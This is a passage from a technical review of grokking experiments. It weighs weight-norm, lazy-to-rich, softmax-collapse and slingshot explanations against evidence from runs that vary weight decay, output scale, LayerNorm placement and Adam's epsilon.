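The 1/λ law is evidence against any explanation of these runs in which weight decay plays no part. Slingshots alone, for example, don't explain why the delay grows tenfold when λ falls tenfold. But other evidence is needed to distinguish explanations based on the norm from those based on the features, because the timing can't do so, as Pracher and colleagues state.

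One test is whether the NTK changes after the network fits the training data, since a fixed-feature model predicts that it won't. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw periodic structure in the kernel strengthen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had leveled off. This rules out a purely fixed-feature account of that network. But the evidence is observational, so the features could have changed alongside the norm without causing the network to generalize.

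They also trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same initial weights, data, η and λ within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair received an added penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of a network already trained on the task. The penalty ended long before either network generalized. On average, the treated networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates and the untreated ones after 20,200. Better features early in training thus shortened the delay by a third with no change in weight decay. However, the penalty gave the treated networks information about how the answers relate to one another, taken from a network whose training data overlapped with their test data. It may also have changed their weight norm.

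Kim's theory can be tested by rescaling only the component of the weights that affects predictions on new inputs. In the linear model, multiplying this component by c after fitting left every training prediction unchanged and shifted the delay in proportion to ln c, as the theory predicts. A comparable experiment on a real network could enlarge the weights along the relevant directions in one run and along the irrelevant directions in another, with the same total norm in both. If Kim is right, the delays would differ. This experiment would be difficult because the directions rotate as the network's features change.

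Kim also predicts that, with momentum, grokking will happen faster under an L2 penalty than under decoupled weight decay. Momentum accumulates the L2 penalty's decay along with the gradient, which speeds up the decay by a factor of 1/(1 − β), whereas decoupled decay bypasses the momentum. At β = 0.95, the L2 penalty should therefore make grokking about 20 times faster at the same η and λ. In the linear model, the measured decay rates differed by a factor of 21. If the loss gradient determined the timing of grokking instead, momentum would speed up both versions about equally. The comparison could show whether decay determines the timing in a given network, but it could not distinguish a norm threshold from decay-driven feature learning, since both predict the same result. Kim has checked the prediction only in the linear model, and it does not carry over directly to Adam, which treats an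 L2 penalty differently.

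## Training with no weight decay

Some networks trained without weight decay generalize late, as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues, and in some of these networks the weight norm was rising at the time. So grokking in general requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. These results also show that the 1/λ law does not hold all the way down to λ = 0, where it would predict that networks never generalize. Many networks trained without decay do fail to generalize, and in many of these cases the cause is rounding error, which can erase gradients still needed for learning.

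### Late generalization with a rising norm

Kumar and colleagues give the clearest counterexample. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23. Each input number was a one-hot vector, all zeros except for a 1 at the number's position. They trained on 90% of the 529 pairs, using squared error and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100 and no weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs first and generalized later, while its weight norm rose. They got the same curves with most other moduli and a wide range of hidden widths.

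This run is hard to explain by weight norm. The network fitted its training data before it generalized, but *Omnigrok* reports that a network below the Goldilocks zone cannot fit its training data. This counts against the possibility that the network started below the zone and grew into it, which would otherwise be consistent with the high test loss that *Omnigrok* reports at small norms.

The run uses 90% of the pairs for training, which is unusually large and well above the 60% at which Nanda and colleagues' transformer no longer showed a delay. This leaves only about 53 pairs for testing, so each one changes test accuracy by almost two percentage points.

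*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) had already reported similar behavior with much less data. Gromov trained a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, on 49% of the pairs, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no regularization. Test loss peaked just before grokking, and the norms of the weight matrices began to grow as grokking set in.

Gromov also worked out a set of weights that solves the task. Hidden unit k applies the weight cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) to the first number n and cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) to the second number m. Squaring the sum of the two produces several waves, one of which depends on n + m:

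cos(2πk(n + m)/p + φ₁ + φ₂).

The output weight for a candidate answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every unit, the contributions to the correct answer add up and the other waves largely cancel. In Gromov's trained networks, the values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, so a network can learn the Fourier solution without weight decay.

Golechha (2024) extended the counterexamples beyond arithmetic. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha observed grokking on MNIST and IMDb without weight decay while the weight norm rose, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking. Golechha suggested other signs of generalization, such as a sharp drop in absolute weight entropy, which *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes as a measure of how spread out the weights' magnitudes are.

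A run by Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, is weaker evidence. They trained a network with 250 hidden units on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with σ = 8, a last layer initialized at zero, and no weight decay. The network generalized, with a shorter delay than under weak decay. But they also held its weight norm constant, and keeping the weights from growing is one of the things weight decay does. The run shows that grokking doesn't need explicit decay or a falling norm, but it doesn't show that this network would have generalized if its norm had been free to change.

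They also used AdamW, and *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) points out that Adam implicitly regularizes the size of the largest weight, so setting λ = 0 does not remove all regularization. The runs of Kumar and colleagues and of Gromov are better evidence because they used plain gradient descent, which avoids this particular bias.

### How rounding error stops training

Nanda and colleagues concluded from their transformer that grokking requires weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that networks like it fail to generalize without decay because of how computers round numbers. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained with cross-entropy on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. Without weight decay, it fits the training set, but its test accuracy stays at chance.

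Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same factor greater than 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. In a homogeneous network, lengthening the weight vector scales the logits this way. After their networks fit the training data, the updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

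As the logits grow further apart, rounding eventually wipes out part of the gradient. Let m be the margin of the correct logit over all the others combined:

m = z_correct − log Σ exp(z_other).

The probability of the correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient on the correct logit is the probability minus 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once e^(−m) is that small, the computed probability is 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

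The margin at which this happens depends on the precision. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives margins of about 5.5 for the 16-bit format bfloat16, 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. With three classes, logits of 9, −9 and −9 are enough to cause collapse in 32-bit arithmetic.

Collapse leaves small gradients on the wrong logits, so the network does not stop changing altogether. Prieto and colleagues tested whether losing the gradient on the correct logit is enough to prevent generalization. They removed that gradient at epoch 6,000 from a network that was already generalizing, and the network stopped improving.

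They also varied the precision of the softmax and the size of the training set. Generalization stopped when collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. Collapse came sooner with less training data, and when networks trained on 40% of the pairs, it came before test accuracy had improved at all in either precision. This would explain why networks can often generalize without weight decay when data are plentiful but not when data are scarce.

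### Restoring generalization without decay

To prevent collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

With this version, called StableMax, the network that had been stuck at chance on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay. Its norm increased substantially as it did so. A few frequencies dominated its output weights, much as in networks trained with decay.

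Their second intervention, the orthogonal gradient, targets the growth of the weights themselves. It removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weight vector w:

g⊥ = g − [(w · g) / (w · w)] w.

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Under plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem the weight norm can never fall. The norm grows much more slowly than usual, which keeps the logits smaller and the effective learning rate higher. The result suggests that the growth of the weights along their own direction causes most of the delay in such runs, but it doesn't show which effect of that growth is responsible.

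StableMax has a confound too, because it changes the loss function as well as preventing the rounding error. In Barron and colleagues' tests with weight decay, StableMax produced margins in the thousands, compared with 18 to 37 for a numerically corrected softmax. Its success therefore doesn't show that rounding was the only obstacle.

Barron and colleagues tested the effect of rounding error more cleanly by rewriting the gradient calculation to keep the small term e^(−m), which leaves the loss mathematically unchanged. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy rose to 61%, then fell to 23% in a sudden loss spike around step 1,250, when the margin reached the 32-bit limit. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%. Rounding error alone can therefore ruin a run without weight decay. But these networks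 had begun to generalize before the spike, so the experiment does not show that exact arithmetic would rescue the network stuck at chance on 40% of the addition pairs.

Even without rounding in the softmax, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so training becomes very slow. In a run with plain gradient descent on 30% of the addition pairs, Prieto and colleagues saw more and more updates become too small to change the stored weights. They could not produce grokking with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent unless they adjusted the learning rate during training. Some networks that seem never to generalize may be learning too slowly for anyone to notice.

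Squared error avoids both problems because larger logits eventually overshoot their targets. This helps explain why the networks of Kumar and colleagues and Gromov could generalize without weight decay. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalize under squared error in the same settings. Softmax collapse can't account for those failures, since squared error doesn't use softmax.

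### A weak feature that grows slowly

A network can generalize late without decay only if some gradient still favors the general solution after the training examples are right. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, calculate this gradient in a simple model. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it determines the label exactly but is weak when ε is small. The other d inputs, written z, are random noise with no relation to the label. The model's prediction is

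f(x) = uv · εy + z · w,

where u, v and the vector w are trainable. What matters for generalization is the core coefficient θ = εuv, because test accuracy depends only on the ratio θ/‖w‖.

Gning and Dohmatob train the model with squared error on n examples, with n somewhat larger than d and u equal to v at the start. The noise weights w adjust first. By chance, the noise inputs correlate with the training labels, and if d is close to n, w can use these correlations to classify nearly every training example correctly. It cannot fit the labels exactly, however. A fraction ρ = 1 − d/n of the squared error remains, and this remainder drives the slow growth of θ:

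dθ/dt ≈ 2ερ θ (1 − β − θ), with β = λ/(ερ).

With no weight decay, β = 0 and θ follows a logistic curve. It grows in proportion to its own size at first, then levels off at 1. A smaller starting value θ₀ therefore delays the rise, and the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀. As θ rises, less is left for the noise weights to fit, and they shrink to zero. Reducing ε tenfold makes the whole process take ten times as long.

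The next table gives the results of their formulas for n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, with θ starting at 0.1. Test accuracy is about 51% once the noise weights have settled. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| λ | β | Final θ | Final test accuracy | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 50% | Never |

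In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, whereas in the sweeps over λ it shortened it, and decay above about 0.00017 keeps the model from reaching 95%. This matched the simulations, in which the model grokked at λ = 0 but not at λ = 0.001. With 395 noise features and a very weak signal, even λ = 0.00001 prevented grokking.

Weight decay does harm here because a weak feature needs large weights. For θ to reach 1 at ε = 0.01, the product uv has to reach 100, which takes u = v = 10. The squared weight norm in the example therefore rises from about 27, after the noise weights have settled, to 200 at the end of training. The weight-norm and circuit-efficiency explanations both assume that the solution that generalizes has the smaller norm. In this model it has the larger norm, and training still reaches it because it lowers the training loss.

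If there are more noise features than examples, the noise weights can fit the training labels exactly. No error then remains to change θ, so without weight decay, test accuracy stays near chance if θ is small. Late generalization at λ = 0 therefore depends on the memorizing solution leaving a small training error.

The model leaves out a hard part of the problem, because its core feature is one of the inputs, whereas a network learning modular addition has to discover its features. Gning and Dohmatob prove that grokking is possible without weight decay and show one way it can happen, but it may therefore have happened differently in the runs of Kumar and colleagues or Gromov.

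### What decay still does where it is present

The counterexamples refute the claim that grokking always needs weight decay or a falling norm, but they don't show that decay has no effect in the runs that use it. Most of the counterexamples differ from the standard transformer experiments in several ways, including the loss function, the optimizer and the amount of training data. Testing whether decay matters in a particular run requires repeating that run without decay and keeping everything else the same.

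Prieto and colleagues compared training with and without weight decay on MNIST, using the cross-entropy recipe from *Omnigrok* (σ = 100 and 200 training images). Without decay, softmax collapse eventually affected every training example and test accuracy stopped improving. With decay, the weight norm fell, collapse receded and test accuracy rose further. Decay clearly had an effect in this run, partly by keeping the arithmetic accurate.

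Weight decay can also help where rounding is not the problem. Gromov found that regularization and adaptive optimizers generally let networks grok in fewer epochs and with less training data, though neither was necessary. Kumar and colleagues raised the weight decay λ from 1 to 5 in a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, and the delay vanished. They suggest that weight decay moves the network out of the lazy regime by forcing its neural tangent kernel to change.

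*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) instead favors the explanation that networks grok when their weight norm reaches a threshold. Five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a spread of about 15%, and the study concludes that weight decay determines how fast a network reaches the threshold. But the study only recorded the norm and did not manipulate it, so the similar values could also be a by-product of weight decay acting on similar networks.

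Setting λ to zero cannot distinguish between these explanations. It lets the logits grow, lowers the effective learning rate as the weights grow, and removes any effect weight decay had on the learning of features. If the network then fails to generalize, any of these changes could be responsible.

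## Changing the output scale to test the lazy-to-rich explanation

The output scale α is a fixed factor that multiplies the network's output. If oversized weights delay generalization only because they make training lazy, then a small enough α should remove the delay even when the weights stay oversized. Kumar and colleagues found this in several networks. The evidence is good for networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent, but much weaker for the transformer on modular addition, where the experiment may also have changed the learning rate and the weight decay.

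### Why a large output scale makes training lazy

Close to its initial weights w₀, a network behaves approximately like its linearized model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a nonlinear function of the input x. The gradients at w₀ act as its features, and they never change. Training is lazy for as long as this approximation holds and becomes rich once the gradients themselves change appreciably.

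The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

K(x, x′) determines how much a training step on example x changes the output at x′. In the lazy regime, K stays nearly constant, so training with squared error ends at the solution of kernel regression, a standard method that predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples.

Suppose the output is h(x) = α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)], so that it starts at zero whatever the value of α. One step of plain gradient descent on squared error changes the weights and the output by

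Δw = −ηα Σ (h_μ − y_μ) ∇f(w, x_μ)

Δh(x) ≈ −ηα² Σ K(x, x_μ) (h_μ − y_μ),

where the sums run over the training examples x_μ with labels y_μ. The output gains a second factor of α because it magnifies any change in f. A network with a large α can therefore fit its training data with a tiny movement of the weights, on the order of 1/α, which leaves the gradients almost unchanged.

A large α also speeds up training, so Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate to η = η₀/α², which cancels the α² in the second equation. All the networks then fit the training data at the same initial speed, but the weights move less in those with a larger α.

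### A regression problem with two controls

Kumar and colleagues studied the effect in a small model whose test loss they could analyze. The inputs are random vectors with D coordinates, each with variance 1/D, and the label depends on one hidden direction β⋆:

y(x) = ½ (β⋆ · x)².

The network has N hidden units and output weights fixed at 1:

f(w, x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), with φ(z) = z + (ε/2) z².

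It uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. Since the task is regression, the grokking delay here is the time between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss.

The target is purely quadratic, while each unit responds to its input both linearly and quadratically, with ε setting the size of the quadratic part. In the initial kernel, linear functions have strength 1/D and most quadratic functions have strength only 2ε²/D². (The paper's main text has ε instead of ε², but its appendix derives ε².) Kernel regression learns the stronger functions first and needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, compared with on the order of D for a network that can change its features.

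Between those two amounts of data, the network can fit its training set with its initial features but must change them to generalize. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalize from 50 examples and generalized late from 120. With 500 examples, its training and test losses fell together.

The second control is kernel-task alignment, which measures how well the initial features suit the task. For any network and dataset, Kumar and colleagues compute it as

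yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²),

where y lists the test labels and K₀ contains the initial kernel's value for every pair of test inputs. Alignment is high when inputs that the initial network treats as similar have similar labels. In the regression model, it rises with ε.

Two averages over the hidden units determine the test loss. One is w̄, the mean of the weight vectors w_i, and the other is M, the mean of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ. The loss is then

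¼ (|β⋆|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + (1/2D²) ‖αεM − β⋆β⋆ᵀ‖² + (α²/D) |w̄|².

The first term is large when the quadratic part of the output has the wrong overall size, and the second is large when the weights point away from β⋆. The third measures how much the network relies on linear functions, which do not help fit a quadratic target.

In a run that grokked, the third term rose first, as the network fit the training labels with linear functions and its test loss went up. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with β⋆, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. The weight norm rose during training, as it did in the modular-addition run.

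### What happens when each control changes

Kumar and colleagues varied α from 1/32 to 16. The delay grew steadily with α and disappeared at small values. The final test loss was also lower at small α. In the limit of very large α, the network becomes kernel regression with its initial features and generalizes poorly however long it trains.

Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, because the initial features then suit the task less well, but it lowered the final test loss. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the weights travel is about yᵀK₀⁻¹y, where y and K₀ are now the labels and kernel on the training set. This is large when the labels fit the kernel badly. The weights then move so far that the linear approximation breaks down, and the network ends up with better features than one that started with moderately good ones.

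Kumar and colleagues also changed alignment by changing only the labels. The initial kernel's eigenvectors are separate patterns of labels, ordered from the one it represents most strongly to the one it represents most weakly. They used one eigenvector at a time as the labels for random inputs. With the strongest, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it did not generalize from the data it had. Neither α nor the initial weight norm explains these differences, but changing the labels also changes which weights would solve the task.

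They also raised alignment by mixing part of the known solution into the random initial weights. A mixture with 20% of the solution was enough to remove the early rise in test loss. This is weaker evidence because the network starts with part of the answer already in its weights.

Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, derived a formula for the gap between test and training loss in this model. Its leading term is proportional to α, inversely proportional to the number of training examples per input dimension, and multiplied by a factor that depends on the course of training. Kumar and colleagues gave this term in an earlier version of their own paper. The formula's predictions were close to the losses in simulations with 3,500 input dimensions and two hidden units.

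In those simulations, networks with a very small α had no delay but trained more slowly. Their learning rate was in effect scaled as 1/α instead of 1/α². Removing the delay between the training and test losses therefore doesn't necessarily make a network generalize sooner, because the time it takes to generalize also depends on how the experimenter adjusts the learning rate.

### Weight norm and output scale as substitutes

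Kumar and colleagues compared changing α with changing the initialization scale σ in the same network. The final test loss and the relative movement of the weights depended on the product σ²α. σ is squared because the quadratic part of the output grows with the square of the weights. Networks with σ = 1/4 and α = 16, σ = 1 and α = 1, and σ = 2 and α = 1/4 had similar loss curves, although their initial norms differed by up to a factor of eight. The initial norm therefore matters in this model mainly through its effect on σ²α.

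Dividing the labels by α has much the same effect as multiplying the output by α, so scaling the labels works too. *Position* (2025), which recommends simple linear models for studying training, combines these changes into a ratio of the initial weights to the target. Smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale or larger labels all lower the ratio and remove the delay.

A defender of the weight-norm explanation could reply that changing α changes the norm the task requires, even though the initial norm stays the same. This is true in the regression model, where the test loss is lowest when M = β⋆β⋆ᵀ/(αε). A larger α therefore requires smaller weights, so the same initial norm can be too small at one output scale and too large at another.

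This reply requires dropping the idea that the critical norm is independent of output scale. It can explain much of the σ²α result, but not the regression run in which the norm rose. In that run, the network started with a smaller norm than the solution that generalized, so by the logic of *Omnigrok* it should have generalized without a delay.

The same objection applies to the MNIST experiment. Kumar and colleagues lowered α from 0.5 to about 0.001, and the delay shrank continuously until it vanished. The network starts with weights nine times their usual size, as in *Omnigrok*, so an α of 0.001 brings its initial outputs back to roughly their normal size. The result doesn't show whether the small α worked by making training richer or by moving the Goldilocks zone up to the network's norm.

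Kumar and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 3 in the teacher-student task from *Omnigrok*, and this controlled the delay. But they found that the delay was partly an artifact of the error threshold used to measure accuracy. The training and test losses fell together throughout. Only accuracy showed a delay, which appeared or disappeared when they changed the threshold for the same run. This weakens the task as evidence for either explanation.

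### The transformer and the learning-rate rule

Kumar and colleagues also varied α in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which trains on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW. The delay was long at α = 0.5, shrank as they lowered α, and disappeared by α = 0.15. They concluded that laziness controls grokking in this setting too.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that the learning-rate rule η = η₀/α² does not suit AdamW. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradient by a similar factor, but AdamW's normalization of the gradient cancels this factor. The weights therefore take steps of about the same size at any α, and the learning rate needs no correction. Applying the rule anyway makes every step four times larger at α = 0.5 than at α = 1. It also makes weight decay four times stronger,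 because η multiplies the decay as well. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.15 would increase both another elevenfold.

Stronger decay and larger steps could each shorten the delay even if laziness plays no role. Stronger decay sped up grokking in the sweeps over λ, and larger steps raise the effective learning rate, which Lyle and colleagues consider a cause of generalization in its own right.

Singh and colleagues write that Kumar and colleagues followed the rule. The appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* recommends the rule for keeping training speeds consistent, but the paper does not state whether the transformer runs used it and links to no code. The confound is therefore likely but not certain.

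A second transformer experiment in the paper has the same problem. After removing the delay with stronger weight decay, Kumar and colleagues brought it back by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. They took this as a sign that laziness and weight decay have opposite effects. The last column of the table shows how strong the decay per step would have been under the rule.

| α | λ | Grokking delay | Decay per step under the rule, relative to α = 1 and λ = 1 |
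|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | None | 20 |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long | 2.6 |

If the runs used the rule, the delay was absent only where weight decay was by far the strongest, so weight decay alone could explain all three results.

### Keeping the learning rate constant

Singh and colleagues tested their objection on Nanda and colleagues' task and transformer design. When they scaled the learning rate by 1/α², a larger α slowed generalization, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With the learning rate fixed at 0.001, a larger α made the network generalize sooner. The agreement in the first case is indirect evidence that Kumar and colleagues also scaled the learning rate by 1/α².

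They attribute the reversal to the softmax. Multiplying the logits by α is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/α, so a larger α makes the predicted probabilities more extreme for the same weights. This changes the gradients throughout training. The explanation is plausible, but their sweep does not separate it from other effects of α. For example, with a smaller α, the network needs larger weights to produce the same logits, while weight decay remains just as strong.

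A constant learning rate doesn't give a clean test of laziness either. Singh and colleagues aim to keep the weight updates equal in size, which they say is the purpose of the 1/α² rule. But in the regression experiments, the rule equalizes the initial speed of the outputs, and lazier networks are supposed to move their weights less. Under AdamW with a constant learning rate, the outputs change about α times as fast as at α = 1. The next table compares the options early in training at α = 0.5, with each quantity relative to its value at α = 1.

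| Setup at α = 0.5 | Size of weight step | Speed of outputs | Decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on squared error, η = η₀/α² | 2 | 1 | No decay |
| AdamW, η = η₀/α² | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AdamW, η = η₀ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AdamW, η = η₀/α and λ = αλ₀ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row comes closest to the gradient-descent experiments because it keeps both the decay and the speed of the outputs constant. Singh and colleagues tested only the settings in the two middle rows. The reversal they found therefore shows that the effect of α in this transformer depends on the learning-rate rule, but it doesn't show that laziness has no effect.

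*Why Do You Grok?* had already described output scaling as "a rough proxy" for the rate of feature learning, but still called the lazy-to-rich transition the most promising theory of grokking.

### Whether the transformer is ever lazy

The lazy-to-rich explanation also requires the network to start out lazy. Singh and colleagues checked for a lazy phase by measuring the effective rank of the transformer's final features on the training examples. The effective rank changed continuously from early in training, including while the network was memorizing. They conclude that the transformer learns features throughout training and never has a distinct lazy phase.

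Kumar and colleagues' own measurements support this. They found that the transformer's loss soon diverged from that of its linearized model, well before the network grokked. They attribute the divergence to weight decay and describe the lazy-to-rich transition as a sufficient but not a necessary cause of delayed feature learning. So the two groups agree that the linearized model describes this transformer only briefly. Late improvement in the features could still cause the late generalization, but "lazy" would then be a poor description of the training before that improvement.

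### Normalizing the signals inside the transformer

Singh and colleagues also changed the delay by inserting LayerNorm at different points in the transformer, while keeping the output scale, learning rate and weight decay the same. The transformer's attention layer combines information from the input positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result.

| Signal that LayerNorm standardizes | Effect on generalization |
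|---|---|
| Input to the feedforward network | Fastest |
| Inputs to both parts | Second fastest of the main variants |
| All inputs to attention | Slightly faster than without LayerNorm |
| Only the inputs that carry content through attention (the values) | Much faster than without LayerNorm, but slower than normalizing the feedforward input |
| Only the inputs that determine where attention goes (the queries and keys) | No generalization within 10,000 epochs |

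Results for each main variant were averaged over five seeds. How fast a variant fitted its training data did not predict how soon it generalized. All the main variants ended up with the periodic structure of the Fourier solution, and the variants that generalized sooner also developed it sooner.

To explain why the feedforward input matters most, Singh and colleagues took a transformer without LayerNorm and recomputed its training loss using only the direction of that input, not its size. During memorization, the recomputed loss was much higher than the ordinary loss, but it fell when the network grokked. The memorizing solution had therefore relied on the size of the input, a shortcut that LayerNorm makes unavailable.

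Normalizing the queries and keys, by contrast, lowered the entropy of the attention scores, so attention concentrated on fewer positions. Singh and colleagues argue that this hinders the Fourier solution, which has to combine information from both input numbers.

These experiments show that the size of internal signals affects the delay even when the output scale is fixed. They don't test laziness directly. They also don't isolate the feedforward shortcut as the cause, because LayerNorm also changes how weight size affects the rest of the network, which changes the effect of weight decay.

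### Which results the objection reaches

Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers. In that setting, the disappearance of the delay at α = 0.15 is no longer good evidence for the lazy-to-rich explanation.

The objection may extend to the teacher-student task, which Kumar and colleagues also trained with AdamW. MNIST is harder to judge because the paper does not state the optimizer or learning rate for that sweep. If they kept AdamW from *Omnigrok*'s setup, they almost certainly did not follow the 1/α² rule, because it would make the learning rate a million times higher at α = 0.001 than at α = 1.

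The results with plain gradient descent and squared error are unaffected, both for the regression model and for the two-layer network trained on modular addition. The 1/α² rule works as Kumar and colleagues intended in these runs, and a change in learning rate cannot alter the strength of weight decay because none is used. In the two-layer network, changing α between 0.5 and 2 could lengthen the delay or remove it. Late feature learning explains both the effect of the output scale and the rise in weight norm in these networks, which the weight-norm explanation does not.

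## Changing Adam's epsilon and the optimizer to test the slingshot explanation

According to the slingshot explanation, bursts of instability late in training let a network generalize when nothing else limits its weights. Thilak and colleagues tested this by raising epsilon, a small constant in Adam's formula, and both the slingshots and the late generalization disappeared. But a larger epsilon also makes Adam's late steps up to 1,000 times smaller, which could prevent generalization by itself. Later experiments traced slingshots to rounding error in the loss. Grokking can occur without slingshots, though they may help some networks trained without weight decay.

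### The slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam, cross-entropy and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps. After fitting the training data, the network went through repeated slingshots, in which the norm of the last layer grew rapidly and then plateaued. At each transition from growth to plateau, the training loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, and test accuracy typically jumped.

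They also measured how much each layer's features changed at every step, relative to their size. The features barely changed while the norm was growing and changed quickly when the growth stopped. Slingshots are therefore compatible with the lazy-to-rich explanation, since a spike could set off late feature learning.

### What a larger epsilon does

Epsilon is the ε that Adam adds to √v̂ in its denominator. For a steady gradient g, each step has size

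η · |g| / (|g| + ε).

When g is much larger than ε, the step is about η regardless of the gradient's size, but when g is much smaller, the step shrinks as g does.

Thilak and colleagues suspected that slingshots happen when the loss surface curves too sharply for the optimizer. They showed that a simplified adaptive optimizer converges on a quadratic loss if the largest curvature is below 2ε/η. With η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 at the default ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 at ε = 10⁻⁵. They therefore predicted that a large enough ε would remove the slingshots.

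The sweep on modular division matched the prediction. Larger epsilon values gave fewer slingshots and later grokking, and every network that grokked also had slingshots. At ε = 10⁻⁵, there were no slingshots and no generalization within 500,000 updates.

However, epsilon also changes the size of ordinary steps, as the formula shows for η = 0.001.

| Gradient | Step at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Reduction |
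|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0010 | 0.00099 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0010 | 0.00050 | 2 times |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00091 | 0.0000099 | 92 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000091 | 0.0000001 | 909 times |

A large epsilon slows all learning once the network has fitted its data and the gradients are tiny, though it hardly matters early in training, when gradients are large. At a gradient of 10⁻⁷, 500,000 updates with ε = 10⁻⁵ move a weight about as far as 5,400 updates with the default ε, and the run with the default needed more than 100,000 updates to start generalizing. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because a network that learns more slowly also keeps larger gradients for longer. Still, the run at ε = 10⁻⁵ may simply have been too short.

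Prieto and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. In some of their runs, a large epsilon dominated the denominator of Adam's update, which stopped grokking before softmax collapse could stop it.

The confound also affects a second result from the sweep. In runs with slingshots, the weights below the last layer turned further from their initial direction, which Thilak and colleagues took as a sign that slingshots may help the network find better features. But the runs without slingshots had ε = 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, so their weights would have moved less anyway.

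Setting ε = 10⁻⁵ does not always prevent slingshots. They still occurred in a small fully connected network trained on synthetic data, where this value gave the highest test accuracy of those tried.

### Replacing Adam

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, all of which divide by a running average of recent gradient sizes. They saw none with gradient descent, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad, which divides by a total over all past gradients and so never enlarges its steps when gradients shrink.

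On modular division, they also trained the transformer by gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 for 1.5 million steps, three times as many as with Adam. Training showed no slingshots, and the network did not generalize at any of three learning rates. As in the epsilon sweep, the network may have failed because its late steps were too small, whether or not slingshots matter. Even at the highest learning rate, 0.1, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves a weight by about 10⁻⁷ per step, about 9,000 times less than under Adam.

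Prieto and colleagues avoided such tiny steps by dividing the learning rate of plain gradient descent by the norm of the full gradient. With enough training data, their networks then began to generalize without weight decay, until softmax collapse stopped them. Generalization can therefore begin without Adam's per-weight scaling, even with cross-entropy.

The squared-error networks of Kumar and colleagues and of Gromov grokked under plain gradient descent, which shows that grokking does not always require slingshots. Nanda and colleagues used an adaptive optimizer and cross-entropy, and many of their one-layer transformers also grokked without slingshots when trained with weight decay.

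Thilak and colleagues report a similar case in their transformer. They rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length and divided the resulting scores by a constant. With a constant of 0.25, training on modular division was stable, but the network still generalized late. They suggest that keeping the weights from growing without limit may matter most, and that slingshots are only one way to limit that growth.

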